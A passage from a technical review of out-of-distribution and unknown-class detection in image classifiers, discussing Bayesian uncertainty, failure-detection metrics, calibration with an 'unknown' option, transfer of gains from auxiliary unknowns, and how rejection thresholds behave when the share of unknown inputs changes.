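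Li and colleagues report a similar but less convincing failure with text. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs from image captions. FPR95 was at least 95% for every score. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have been confident because it was right. Under the definitions above, this tests covariate shift rather than unknown classes.

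### Larger networks, ensembles and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Their evidence suggests that scale greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the maximum logit as the score, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 85% for a small ResNet-18 and 45% for the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. Even with that network, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%.

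Their objection to ensembles and other Bayesian methods starts with a thought experiment. With unlimited data from the known classes, a model would become certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Unknown classes would still exist, so high epistemic uncertainty can't be the same thing as belonging to an unknown class. In a small experiment, they gave a three-class classifier a Bayesian last layer and found that it got worse at detecting unknown classes as the training data from the known classes grew. But the thought experiment assumes that data from the known classes determine every parameter. A flexible network may have many parameter settings that agree on the known classes and differ elsewhere, so some epistemic uncertainty would remain.

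They also found that outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on known classes when the pictures are altered or come from other datasets. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597, OpenOOD's auxiliary set, its accuracy on these pictures fell by more than 10%. Detection improved on most unknown datasets, though not on handwritten digits. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of pictures, including some it should have recognised. They tested only one network design with one auxiliary set, so the effect could differ with others.

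Adding an extra class for unknowns worked only when the test unknowns resembled those in the extra class. A network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class, could detect bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice. However, a developer would normally use far more than two kinds of object in the extra class. Summing the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

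Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is among the known samples, have a different problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, known and unknown inputs are single numbers drawn from normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs assigns −2 a lower probability density than 1. Yet −2 is much less likely than 1 to be unknown, because it lies on the side away from the unknowns. A detector needs to compare the two distributions, as GROOD does, but a generative model supplies only the known one.

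Li and colleagues identify a real limit of current detectors but don't offer a detector without it. They conclude that researchers should develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but any such method would need either a representative sample of future unknowns or an assumed distribution like GROOD's.

### Exact Bayesian inference

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible weights. Training updates the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training data. The network then averages the predictions made with different weights, according to their posterior probability. Many researchers expect these networks to detect unknowns well because the plausible weights should agree on known inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

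*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) shows that a model can do Bayesian inference correctly and still have no epistemic uncertainty about inputs unlike its training data. This happens, for example, if the model has only two hypotheses, which give different answers for every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty is left for any input, so it can't be used to detect unknowns.

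Real networks have far more hypotheses, and researchers can usually only approximate the posterior, so poor detection might be the approximation's fault. Henning and colleagues got around this by studying infinitely wide networks on regression problems. With a suitable prior, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, for which the posterior is exact. A function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, and the network's design determines it. The epistemic uncertainty at a new input $x_*$ is

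$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training. The second is the reduction due to the training inputs $x_i$, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and the new input.

Even with exact inference, the choice of kernel can determine whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, depends only on the distance between two inputs. With a length scale $\ell$ of 1 and a single noise-free training point, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3, so high uncertainty reliably indicates an unfamiliar input. The kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$, for inputs that are single numbers, allows only straight lines through the origin. One noise-free training point away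 from zero fixes the line, so the variance is 0 everywhere.

Henning and colleagues compared the RBF kernel with the kernel of a ReLU network on points from two clusters. Uncertainty from the RBF kernel followed the clusters closely, while uncertainty from the ReLU kernel was visibly less suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ReLU network's uncertainty varies across the input space even before training, and they found no sign that its kernel measures distance. Networks of finite width behaved similarly when their posterior was sampled with a slow but accurate method.

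The choice of network can also help. In a longer study, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) found that networks with cosine or RBF units produce uncertainty much like the RBF kernel's on such small problems. When they applied exact inference with a ReLU network to handwritten digits, however, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison of extremes shows that the ranking can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

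They also found that better predictions can come with worse detection. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had half the test error of the RBF kernel. Its uncertainty also stayed low far from the data, because the kernel extends the pattern there. That low uncertainty is justified if the pattern continues, but it is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Papers that introduce a new approximation to the posterior often report how well it detects unknowns, which suggests that the true posterior would detect them well. If it wouldn't, a higher AUROC is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate, and could even result from the approximation's errors. These experiments use small problems, mostly regression, so they don't establish how the exact posterior of a large image classifier would behave. But they do refute the idea that correct Bayesian inference guarantees good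 detection.

### Scoring all failures together

One proposed replacement keeps the unknown classes but changes what counts as success. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but test something else. If a classifier calls a blurry cow a camel, an OOD test rewards the detector for accepting the picture, because cows are a known class. Jaeger and colleagues would reward it for rejecting the picture, and they treat unknown classes as one source of mistakes among several.

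They measure this with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels four pictures and only its third most confident label is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four pictures gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, for an average of about 15%. If the mistake had the lowest confidence, the average would be about 6%. A more accurate classifier also gets a lower AURC, so a method can't look good just because it makes more mistakes that are easy to catch.

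Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several fields on ordinary test pictures, altered pictures, new subclasses of known classes and unknown classes. In the tests with unknown classes, they left out pictures of known classes that the classifier got wrong, to keep the focus on the new classes. These are AURC figures, where lower is better, for two scores with a vision transformer, a type of image network.

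| Test | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary pictures | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 0.98% | 1.60% |
| CIFAR-100 groups, new subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as unknown | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as unknown | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Wildlife photographs, with withheld species as unknown | 26.7% | 36.0% |

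No published method beat the simple softmax baselines across all the tests. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods are useful mainly for far unknowns. But with this network, the Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest AURC of the nine scores they tried when CIFAR-100 was unknown, which they class as a near test. Their broader point, that a score that does well on unknown classes can do worse on a classifier's other mistakes, is better supported.

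They also found that rounding had put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. At the usual 32-bit precision, many very high probabilities are rounded to exactly 1, which erases their order. With the same transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 86% at 32 bits and 95% at 64 bits. Rounding may partly explain some published advantages over the baseline.

### Calibrated probabilities that include abstention

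An operator may want calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking, but calibration can fail when unknown classes are present. Lyu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation pictures from known classes. In ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 classification, it cut the expected calibration error from 6.9% to 1.1%. In their test with six known and four unknown classes, it cut the error only from 34.6% to 23.0%. OpenMax, an open-set method, still had an error of 19.7% after the same adjustment.

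Some of this gap is unavoidable if developers calibrate only on known classes. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the known pictures it rates at 90% confidence. If 40% of the pictures it rates at 90% are unknown, it is right on only 54% of them, because it gets every unknown picture wrong. Developers can't estimate the proportion of unknown pictures from known samples, and it may change after deployment.

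Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz try to give the model a probability for "none of these" without using unknown samples. Their method, unified uncertainty calibration, has three steps:

1. Compute an epistemic uncertainty score $u(x)$ for known validation pictures and relabel the most uncertain 5% as "unknown".
2. Learn a function $\tau$ that turns $u(x)$ into an extra logit, so that the probabilities fit the new labels.
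3. For each new input, apply the softmax to the known-class logits and $\tau(u(x))$ together.

For example, if the cow and camel logits are 4 and 1 and the extra logit is 2, the model gives "cow" 84%, "camel" 4% and "unknown" 11%. If the extra logit rises to 6, "unknown" gets 88%. The usual alternative, a fixed threshold on $u(x)$, gives "unknown" a probability of either 0 or 1, however close $u(x)$ is to the threshold.

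They compared the two approaches on ImageNet, counting "unknown" as the only correct answer for a picture of an unknown class. With a nearest-neighbour uncertainty score, their method lowered the error on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near sets, from 73% to 68%, and the calibration error from 35% to 31%. The method barely changed the error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Calibration got about three points worse on artistic versions of known classes.

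The model still gave a known label to about two-thirds of the unknown pictures in NINCO, despite useful gains. The method learns what "unknown" means from unusual pictures of known classes, so its probabilities can be well calibrated for those pictures and still be wrong about a screwdriver, or about how often screwdrivers will appear. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that estimating uncertainty may be impossible without strong assumptions.

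### Different measures for different tasks

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that the measure that was best at detecting unknown classes did not also do well at other tasks, so detecting unknown classes is not a good general test of uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the loss a model could expect to avoid if it learned the true class probabilities, so each choice of loss gives a different measure. Log loss gives the mutual information described above. Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, gives a measure that is above zero only when the plausible models choose different classes. If one network gives "cow" 90% and another gives it 60%, the mutual information is 0.06 and the zero-one measure is 0, because both networks choose "cow".

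With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the unknowns, mutual information had an AUROC of 87% and the zero-one measure 78%. But in active learning, where a model chooses the samples that people should label next, the zero-one measure did better, reaching a given accuracy with the fewest labels. The best measure for deciding when to abstain was total uncertainty (aleatoric and epistemic together), computed with the same loss used to grade the answers.

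A developer who chose a measure by its AUROC on unknown classes would therefore have picked the wrong one for active learning. Hofman and colleagues also warn against assuming that mutual information is best for every set of unknowns, since results depend on how evaluators build the set. Jaeger and colleagues, for instance, found no clear advantage for mutual information over an aleatoric measure on new classes. This doesn't contradict Hofman and colleagues' result, because their test compared only epistemic measures.

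### The need to reject unknown classes

A defender of unknown-class tests can accept much of this criticism and still want to run them. A classifier for cows and camels will mislabel a screwdriver whichever animal it picks, so an operator needs a way to set the picture aside. Lyu and colleagues point to robots, for which a wrong label can be catastrophic, and Hofman and colleagues say that separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is essential for reliability. The proposed replacements for these tests also need unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues include unknown classes among the sources of failure, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz test their method on five unknown datasets.

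A score that measures uncertainty about the known classes can still be useful for detecting new ones, just as a smoke alarm is useful for detecting fire even though it only senses particles. The score has to reject enough unknown pictures, and only a test can establish whether it does. This is a good answer to the claim by Li and colleagues that detecting new classes with standard methods is "often not a sensible objective whatsoever". The overlap between the features of cats and dogs limits how well a detector can do with those features, but it is still worth measuring how well it does.

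The reply doesn't justify using unknown classes as a general test of uncertainty. A model can pass such a test for reasons unrelated to an accurate posterior, and a model with exact inference can fail it by being certain about inputs it has never seen. Detecting unknowns well also doesn't make a model's probabilities trustworthy. A developer who wants to claim good detection, an accurate posterior or trustworthy probabilities has to test each one separately.

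The objection about other kinds of failure is also valid, but it matters more to some operators than to others. Someone who sorts farm photographs may be harmed more by errors on blurry photographs of cows than by errors on photographs of screwdrivers, and should prefer a test that counts both. Someone who is mainly concerned about unknown objects can reasonably use AUROC or OSCR, as long as they claim only that the model rejects unknowns like those in the test.

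## Whether gains from auxiliary unknowns carry over to unseen ones

Supporters of the calibrated view expect a detector fitted on some unknown classes to get better at rejecting others too, while supporters of the blind view suspect that it mostly improves on the classes used to fit it. Researchers can check this by fitting a detector on one group of unknowns, then comparing it with a detector fitted without any, both on that group and on a new one. The gain carries over fully if it is as large on the new group as on the original.

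### The three-dataset test

An early version of this check is OD-test, which Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed because tests with only one known and one unknown dataset gave results that were too optimistic. Their test uses three datasets:

1. Train a network on the known dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold using a second dataset, such as handwritten digits, as auxiliary unknowns.
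3. Test the detector on new known pictures and on a third dataset, such as pictures of clothing.

They ran it on combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 triplets for each method. For comparison, they ran the two-dataset version on 46 pairs. They measured accuracy with known and unknown samples weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy fell most for an ordinary classifier trained to separate the known dataset from the auxiliary one. Its accuracy was close to perfect when the test unknowns came from the auxiliary dataset, but averaged 68% when they came from a third dataset. If it still accepted nearly all the known pictures, it must have rejected only about 36% of the unknown ones. In general, testing on unknowns from the auxiliary dataset exaggerated results most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to them.

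ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, did best, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Two methods designed to measure uncertainty, one of them an ensemble of five networks, did worse than a linear classifier on the logits.

These figures may understate what a developer with more data could achieve, since each detector was given only one auxiliary dataset. Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to use the most varied unknowns they can get. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a detector could rank the third dataset correctly and still score badly because its threshold was misplaced.

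### New classes from the same dataset

In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) tested whether gains from auxiliary classes carry over to unseen classes when all the classes come from one dataset. They divided CIFAR-100 into 60 known classes, 20 auxiliary classes and 20 classes that appear only in the test. They kept each of the dataset's 20 broader groups of classes together, so no auxiliary class shared a group with a test-only class. They divided the people in two collections of face photographs in a similar way.

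Each classifier gets two scores. The "unbiased" score counts only pictures of the test-only classes, and the "biased" score also counts new pictures of the auxiliary classes. The known classes come from the same dataset as the unknown ones, so recognising the dataset doesn't help with either score. The gap between the scores therefore comes from the classifier's earlier exposure to the auxiliary classes.

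Auxiliary classes improved the biased score by up to about 30 percentage points compared with the same classifier trained without them. That largest gain was in the share of known faces correctly classified at a very low false positive rate. The unbiased gains were generally smaller and depended on the classifier. These are the results when the classifier accepts 1% of unknowns:

| Classifier | Effect of auxiliary classes on the unbiased score |
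|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Loss on CIFAR-100, marginal gains on faces |
| Neural network with the entropic open-set loss | Gain |
| Extreme value machine, which sets each class's boundary using its most extreme samples | Gain, except on one face collection |

The experiment probably doesn't exaggerate these gains, because Koch and colleagues chose each classifier's settings for the version without auxiliary classes and then reused them for the version with auxiliary classes, which may have favoured the first version.

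Some of the benefit doesn't require real unknowns. When Koch and colleagues replaced the auxiliary classes with mixtures of known samples, the extreme value machine did at least as well on the test-only CIFAR-100 classes as it had with real auxiliary classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier got worse, apparently because some mixtures of two classes overlapped with a third. After they discarded mixtures that lay too close to any class centre, the nearest-neighbour classifier's AUROC rose to as much as 3.4 points above that of the version without auxiliary data.

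### How much of a reported gain survives

Developers usually take auxiliary unknowns from other datasets, so a detector may learn to recognise the dataset itself. Lee and Kang measured this effect with the two protocols described earlier. Both test the detector on the same pictures, but it learns either from the rest of the dataset those pictures come from (same-source) or only from the other unknown datasets (held-out-source).

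They call the difference inflation. If $w(t)$ is the same-source AUROC for an unknown dataset $t$, and $h(t)$ is the held-out one, the inflation over a set $T$ of datasets is

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

For example, if a detector reaches 95% on textures after training on other images from the same texture dataset, but 90% after training on every dataset except that one, the five-point difference is included in the average.

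Lee and Kang used 11 publicly available ImageNet networks with five unknown datasets. They also trained six network designs on CIFAR-100, three times each, and used these with six unknown datasets. They then left all the networks unchanged and fitted only the detectors that use the networks' outputs.

They also needed a strong score that involves no fitting, to show how much a fit adds. Theirs, called VarRatio, starts from the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_1, \dots, d_C$ between an input and the centres of the $C$ known classes:

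$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

A low score here means the input is familiar. The score is low when the input is close to one class centre and its distances to the centres vary a lot.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the networks. The 13 summary numbers include the distance to the nearest centre, the energy and the gap between the top two logits.

| What the developer fits | ImageNet, same-source | ImageNet, held-out | CIFAR-100, same-source | CIFAR-100, held-out |
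|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Small network on the same 13 numbers | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear fit on the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Small network on the features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

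The linear fit is a weighted sum of the features. On ImageNet, its same-source AUROC is 98.91%, which is 9.78 points higher than VarRatio's 89.13%. When the fit leaves out the test dataset, its AUROC drops to 91.65%, which is 2.52 points higher than VarRatio's. The other 7.26 points, about three quarters of the original gain, came from having seen the dataset. The detector misorders about one in 92 pairs of known and unknown pictures under the same-source protocol, and about one in 12 under the held-out protocol.

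On CIFAR-100, the same fit appears to improve on VarRatio, which uses no fitting, by 13.67 points, from 80.84% to 94.51%. But its held-out AUROC is 74.70%, 6.14 points below VarRatio. A developer who compared the two detectors using same-source results would choose the one that does worse on new datasets.

FPR95 shows more directly how often an operator would accept unknown pictures. With the linear fit on ImageNet, the share accepted is 5% in the same-source test and 35% in the held-out one, compared with 42% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it is 26% in the same-source test and 80% in the held-out one, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

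These averages do not come from a single network or dataset. The linear fit's inflation ranged from 4.5 to 10.9 points across the ImageNet networks and from 15.3 to 29.9 points across the CIFAR-100 designs. On ImageNet, the inflation was largest for SSB-hard, one of the near datasets, at 15.1 points, and smallest for OpenImage-O, at 2.8 points.

### Why a detector learns which dataset it sees

Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training pictures, doesn't explain the gap, because the same-source test uses new pictures. Lee and Kang also found that the held-out AUROC on ImageNet hardly changed, falling from 90.15% to 89.81%, when they kept the 13 summary numbers as the input and increased the adjustable weights from 13 to about 540,000.

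It matters much more whether the detector's features identify which known class an input is near. Suppose the known classes are dogs, cats and trucks. A wolf's distances to their centres are 4, 9 and 9, and a tractor's are 9, 9 and 4. A detector trained on wolves can weight the distance to dogs separately, which helps little with tractors. If the developer sorts each list from smallest to largest, both become 4, 9 and 9, so anything the detector learns from wolves also applies to tractors.

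Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to sorted and unsorted lists of distances. On ImageNet, inflation was 3.1 points with sorted lists and 8.3 with unsorted ones, and on CIFAR-100 it was 6.8 and 16.8, respectively. The unsorted lists gave more inflation on all 17 networks, even though both lists contain the same numbers and both detectors use the same number of weights.

But sorting doesn't always produce a better detector. The sorted version had the higher held-out AUROC on CIFAR-100 (80.0% vs. 76.1%), while the unsorted version was slightly ahead on ImageNet (90.1% vs. 88.9%). Knowing which class an input is near made the same-source result less trustworthy on both datasets, but on ImageNet it also provided some information that carried over to the held-out unknowns.

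For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average known sample to the average sample of unknown dataset $t$, in units that take account of how much the features vary. A same-source fit points along this arrow and gets the full separation, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. A held-out fit points along the average arrow for the other datasets. If the angle between the two directions is $\theta_t$, the held-out fit gets only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, so the loss is

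$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

This loss is measured in $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike AUROC, this scale doesn't compress differences between very good detectors.

With the 13 summary numbers, which don't reveal the nearest class, the arrows had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.89. The formula therefore predicts a loss of about 0.18, and the measured loss was 0.17. With 13 random combinations of features, which can reveal the class, the average length was 0.55 and the average cosine was 0.40. The predicted loss was 0.33, and the measured loss was 0.41. The random combinations lost more, despite starting with much less separation, because the unknown datasets lay in such different directions.

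Across 274 combinations of input and network, predicted and measured losses correlated at 0.975. The formula is approximate, since measured losses ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted ones. A developer can calculate it from auxiliary unknowns alone, but needs at least two auxiliary datasets to measure an angle.

Adding auxiliary datasets reduced the loss. With unsorted distances on ImageNet, held-out AUROC rose from 84.8% with one dataset to 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five. This supports the argument that varied auxiliary unknowns are more useful. But even with five datasets, the CIFAR-100 detector still scored below VarRatio, which uses no auxiliary data.

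### Tuning a single constant

Lee and Kang found one use of auxiliary unknowns with practically no inflation. A related score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the nearest distance:

$$\min_c d_c(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

A developer has to choose only the constant $\alpha$. When Lee and Kang chose it on the dataset used for the test, as in the table above, inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset and used it for every test, inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

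The constant $\alpha$ can store little information about a particular dataset. It sets the balance between two quantities, neither of which identifies the nearest class, so no value of $\alpha$ can treat inputs near dogs differently from inputs near trucks.

The near-zero figures also partly reflect how Lee and Kang set up the comparison. The validation pictures used to tune the constant come from a dataset that is also one of the test sets, but none come from the other four ImageNet test sets or the other five for CIFAR-100. On those other sets, the experiment compares a constant chosen on one outside dataset with a constant chosen on several. The result still suggests that developers don't need many datasets to choose this constant.

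A gain that isn't inflated can still be small. Choosing the constant $\alpha$ on the validation dataset gave an AUROC of 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as VarRatio without tuning. This was better than setting $\alpha$ to zero, which leaves only the nearest Mahalanobis distance and averaged about 87% and 79% in a separate comparison. Lee and Kang also tried choosing $\alpha$ by using known classes as pretend unknowns, following Mondal and colleagues, but the result on CIFAR-100 fell short of VarRatio.

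### Outlier exposure on larger benchmarks

Lee and Kang's results apply to detectors added to a finished network. Outlier exposure changes the network itself, and it can use far more varied pictures than five or six benchmark datasets provide, so its gains might carry over better.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that training with auxiliary unknowns works well on small benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC on six unknown datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%. On open-set tests with withheld or related classes, it raised the average from 90.3% to 93.6%.

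They then tried it on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where the unknowns are other classes of the same general kind. Each has an easier and a harder set of unknown classes. They used two sources of auxiliary pictures: Places, which contains scenes, and YFCC15M, a large general collection of photographs. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum logit.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | No auxiliary unknowns | Outlier exposure with Places | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M |
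|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Easier | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Harder | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| Birds | Easier | 88% | 79% | 75% |
| Birds | Harder | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| Cars | Easier | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| Cars | Harder | 82% | 79% | 71% |
| Aircraft | Easier | 91% | 88% | 74% |
| Aircraft | Harder | 83% | 79% | 67% |

The eight results average 84% without auxiliary unknowns, 81% with Places and 74% with YFCC15M. (These averages come from the individual results, because the averages printed in the paper for outlier exposure don't match them.)

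Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure to scale. They attribute much of the earlier success to overlap between the auxiliary and test pictures, which lay close together in the network's feature space. They also found it hard to collect auxiliary pictures that cover all the ways an input can differ from a large known dataset.

Overlap is a plausible explanation, but the size of the benchmark is probably not the main cause. ImageNet is by far the largest of the four known sets, and outlier exposure with Places slightly improved detection there. The biggest loss with Places was on birds, a collection with only 200 classes. A network probably learns little about the difference between two similar species from images of landscapes and buildings. The same problem arose earlier with web photographs and manufacturing defects.

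The experiment also changed the known classes, the network and the auxiliary images at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It does show that a large, varied auxiliary collection can make detection worse, because YFCC15M lowered the AUROC in all eight tests.

### What learning theory requires

These experiments cover particular datasets, so a developer might want a theorem that guarantees good detection of any unknown class. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether such a guarantee is possible. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training samples, will with high probability get as close as desired to the best available rule.

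"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" identifies a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and proves that no algorithm can succeed in some settings. For example, if an unknown species looks exactly like a known one in photographs, any detector that accepts the known species will accept the unknown one too. Training on more pictures of the known species, or on auxiliary pictures of other animals, won't help.

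The impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee for every combination of known and unknown classes, but not good detection in a particular application. Fang and Li point out that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios. Lee and Kang cite an earlier version of this work to support their point that theory doesn't generally guarantee that a rule fitted on one kind of unknown will carry over to another.

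Garov and Chaudhuri consider the earlier theory too pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of training samples must be enough for every problem of a given type, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can vary by problem. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition.

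Suppose a detector accepts every input within a set distance of a training sample. If unknown inputs can come closer to known ones, the developer has to reduce that distance, and then needs more training samples to avoid rejecting new known inputs. Some number of samples may be enough for each gap between known and unknown inputs, but no single number is enough for all gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms and sample sizes for the cases they show to be learnable. But if a sample size depends on the gap, a developer can't use it without knowing how close future unknowns will come to known inputs.

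### Uses that the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using auxiliary unknowns to tune one or two settings of a simple detector. Lee and Kang's single constant carried over to new datasets, and ODIN, which has two settings, did best in the three-dataset test. Developers should first check whether a score that needs no tuning works just as well, as VarRatio did.

Training the network on auxiliary unknowns can also help with unseen classes, especially when the auxiliary pictures resemble the unknowns the system is likely to meet. The neural network in LORD improved on test-only classes from its own dataset, and the road-scene detectors of Ilyas and colleagues performed almost as well when the researchers removed the test objects from the training list. For a bird classifier, other bird species would probably be more useful than a much larger collection of landscapes, although Wang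 and colleagues didn't test that.

The case for fitting a flexible detector to a network's features is much weaker. A developer with five auxiliary datasets can check whether fitting helps by fitting the detector five times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and comparing the average result on the omitted datasets with that of an unfitted score. In Lee and Kang's experiments, the linear fit would have passed this check on ImageNet and failed it on CIFAR-100. The check requires no new data, but it only covers transfer between unknowns that differ as much as the five datasets do.

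## Whether a rejection threshold chosen in advance holds up

Most of the gains and losses described so far are differences in AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. A deployed system uses a single threshold, which its operator has to choose before seeing the unknowns. Suppose a detector scores every known picture above 0.8 and every unknown one between 0.5 and 0.7. Its AUROC is 100% because some threshold, such as 0.75, separates the two groups perfectly, but if the operator has chosen 0.4, the detector accepts every unknown.

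### The share of unknown inputs

Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95% of known samples and 40% of unknown ones (an FPR95 of 40%). If it receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown, it will reject 495 of the 9,900 knowns and 60 of the 100 unknowns. An operator who checks all 555 rejected inputs will find that about one in nine is unknown.

The same detector with the same threshold gives very different results when unknowns are more common:

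| Unknown inputs | Knowns wrongly rejected | Unknowns caught | Unknowns accepted | Share of rejected inputs that are unknown | Share of accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 60 | 40 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 450 | 600 | 400 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 92% | 30% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all three rows. When 1% of inputs are unknown, most rejections are false alarms, but almost everything the system accepts is known. When half are unknown, the operator can trust the rejections, but three in ten accepted inputs are unknown and get a wrong label.

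When 1% of inputs are unknown, the detector makes 535 errors per 10,000 inputs, while a system that accepted everything would make only 100. If accepting an unknown is as harmful as rejecting a known, the detector is worth using only when more than one input in 13 is unknown. At 1%, an operator may still want it, but only if accepting an unknown is more than about eight times as harmful.

### Operational open-set accuracy

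To weigh these errors in advance, an operator needs examples of unknowns and an estimate of how common they will be. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, build both into one measure. For a threshold $\theta$, they define open-set accuracy as

$$\mathrm{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)\big)$$

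CCR and FPR are the two quantities in the OSCR curve, so the first term counts known samples that the system both accepts and labels correctly, and the second counts rejected unknowns. The weight $\alpha$ is usually the share of known samples in the data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect validation pictures of the known classes and a "surrogate set" of auxiliary unknowns.
2. Calculate the open-set accuracy at every threshold and keep the threshold with the highest value.
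3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to new known pictures and to unknowns from other sources. The result is the operational open-set accuracy.

The threshold chosen in the second step depends on the weight given to unknowns. Suppose one threshold has a CCR of 80% and rejects 50% of unknowns, while a stricter one has a CCR of 70% and rejects 75%. If half the inputs are unknown, the stricter threshold correctly classifies or rejects 72.5% of all inputs, compared with 65% for the looser one. If a tenth are unknown, the stricter threshold is worse, at 70.5% compared with 77%.

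Cruz and colleagues used the measure to test PostMax, their own detector for already trained classifiers. PostMax divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector, then converts the result into a probability using a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The division helps because unknowns tended to have longer feature vectors than knowns in the large ImageNet networks they studied. Dhamija and colleagues had seen the opposite in smaller networks.

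The main experiment set the thresholds with 10,000 known pictures and 9,800 unknown ones from 21K-P Hard, which OpenOOD calls SSB-hard. PostMax had the highest operational accuracy of five methods with both networks tested, on all seven test collections. A second experiment changed the known pictures and took the unknown pictures for setting the thresholds from an easier collection, 21K-P Easy. The table compares PostMax with the top softmax probability on one network, a vision transformer.

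| Surrogate set | Test unknowns | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, softmax | Operational accuracy, PostMax | Operational accuracy, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21K-P Hard | OpenImage-O | 95% | 88% | 86.4% | 81.4% |
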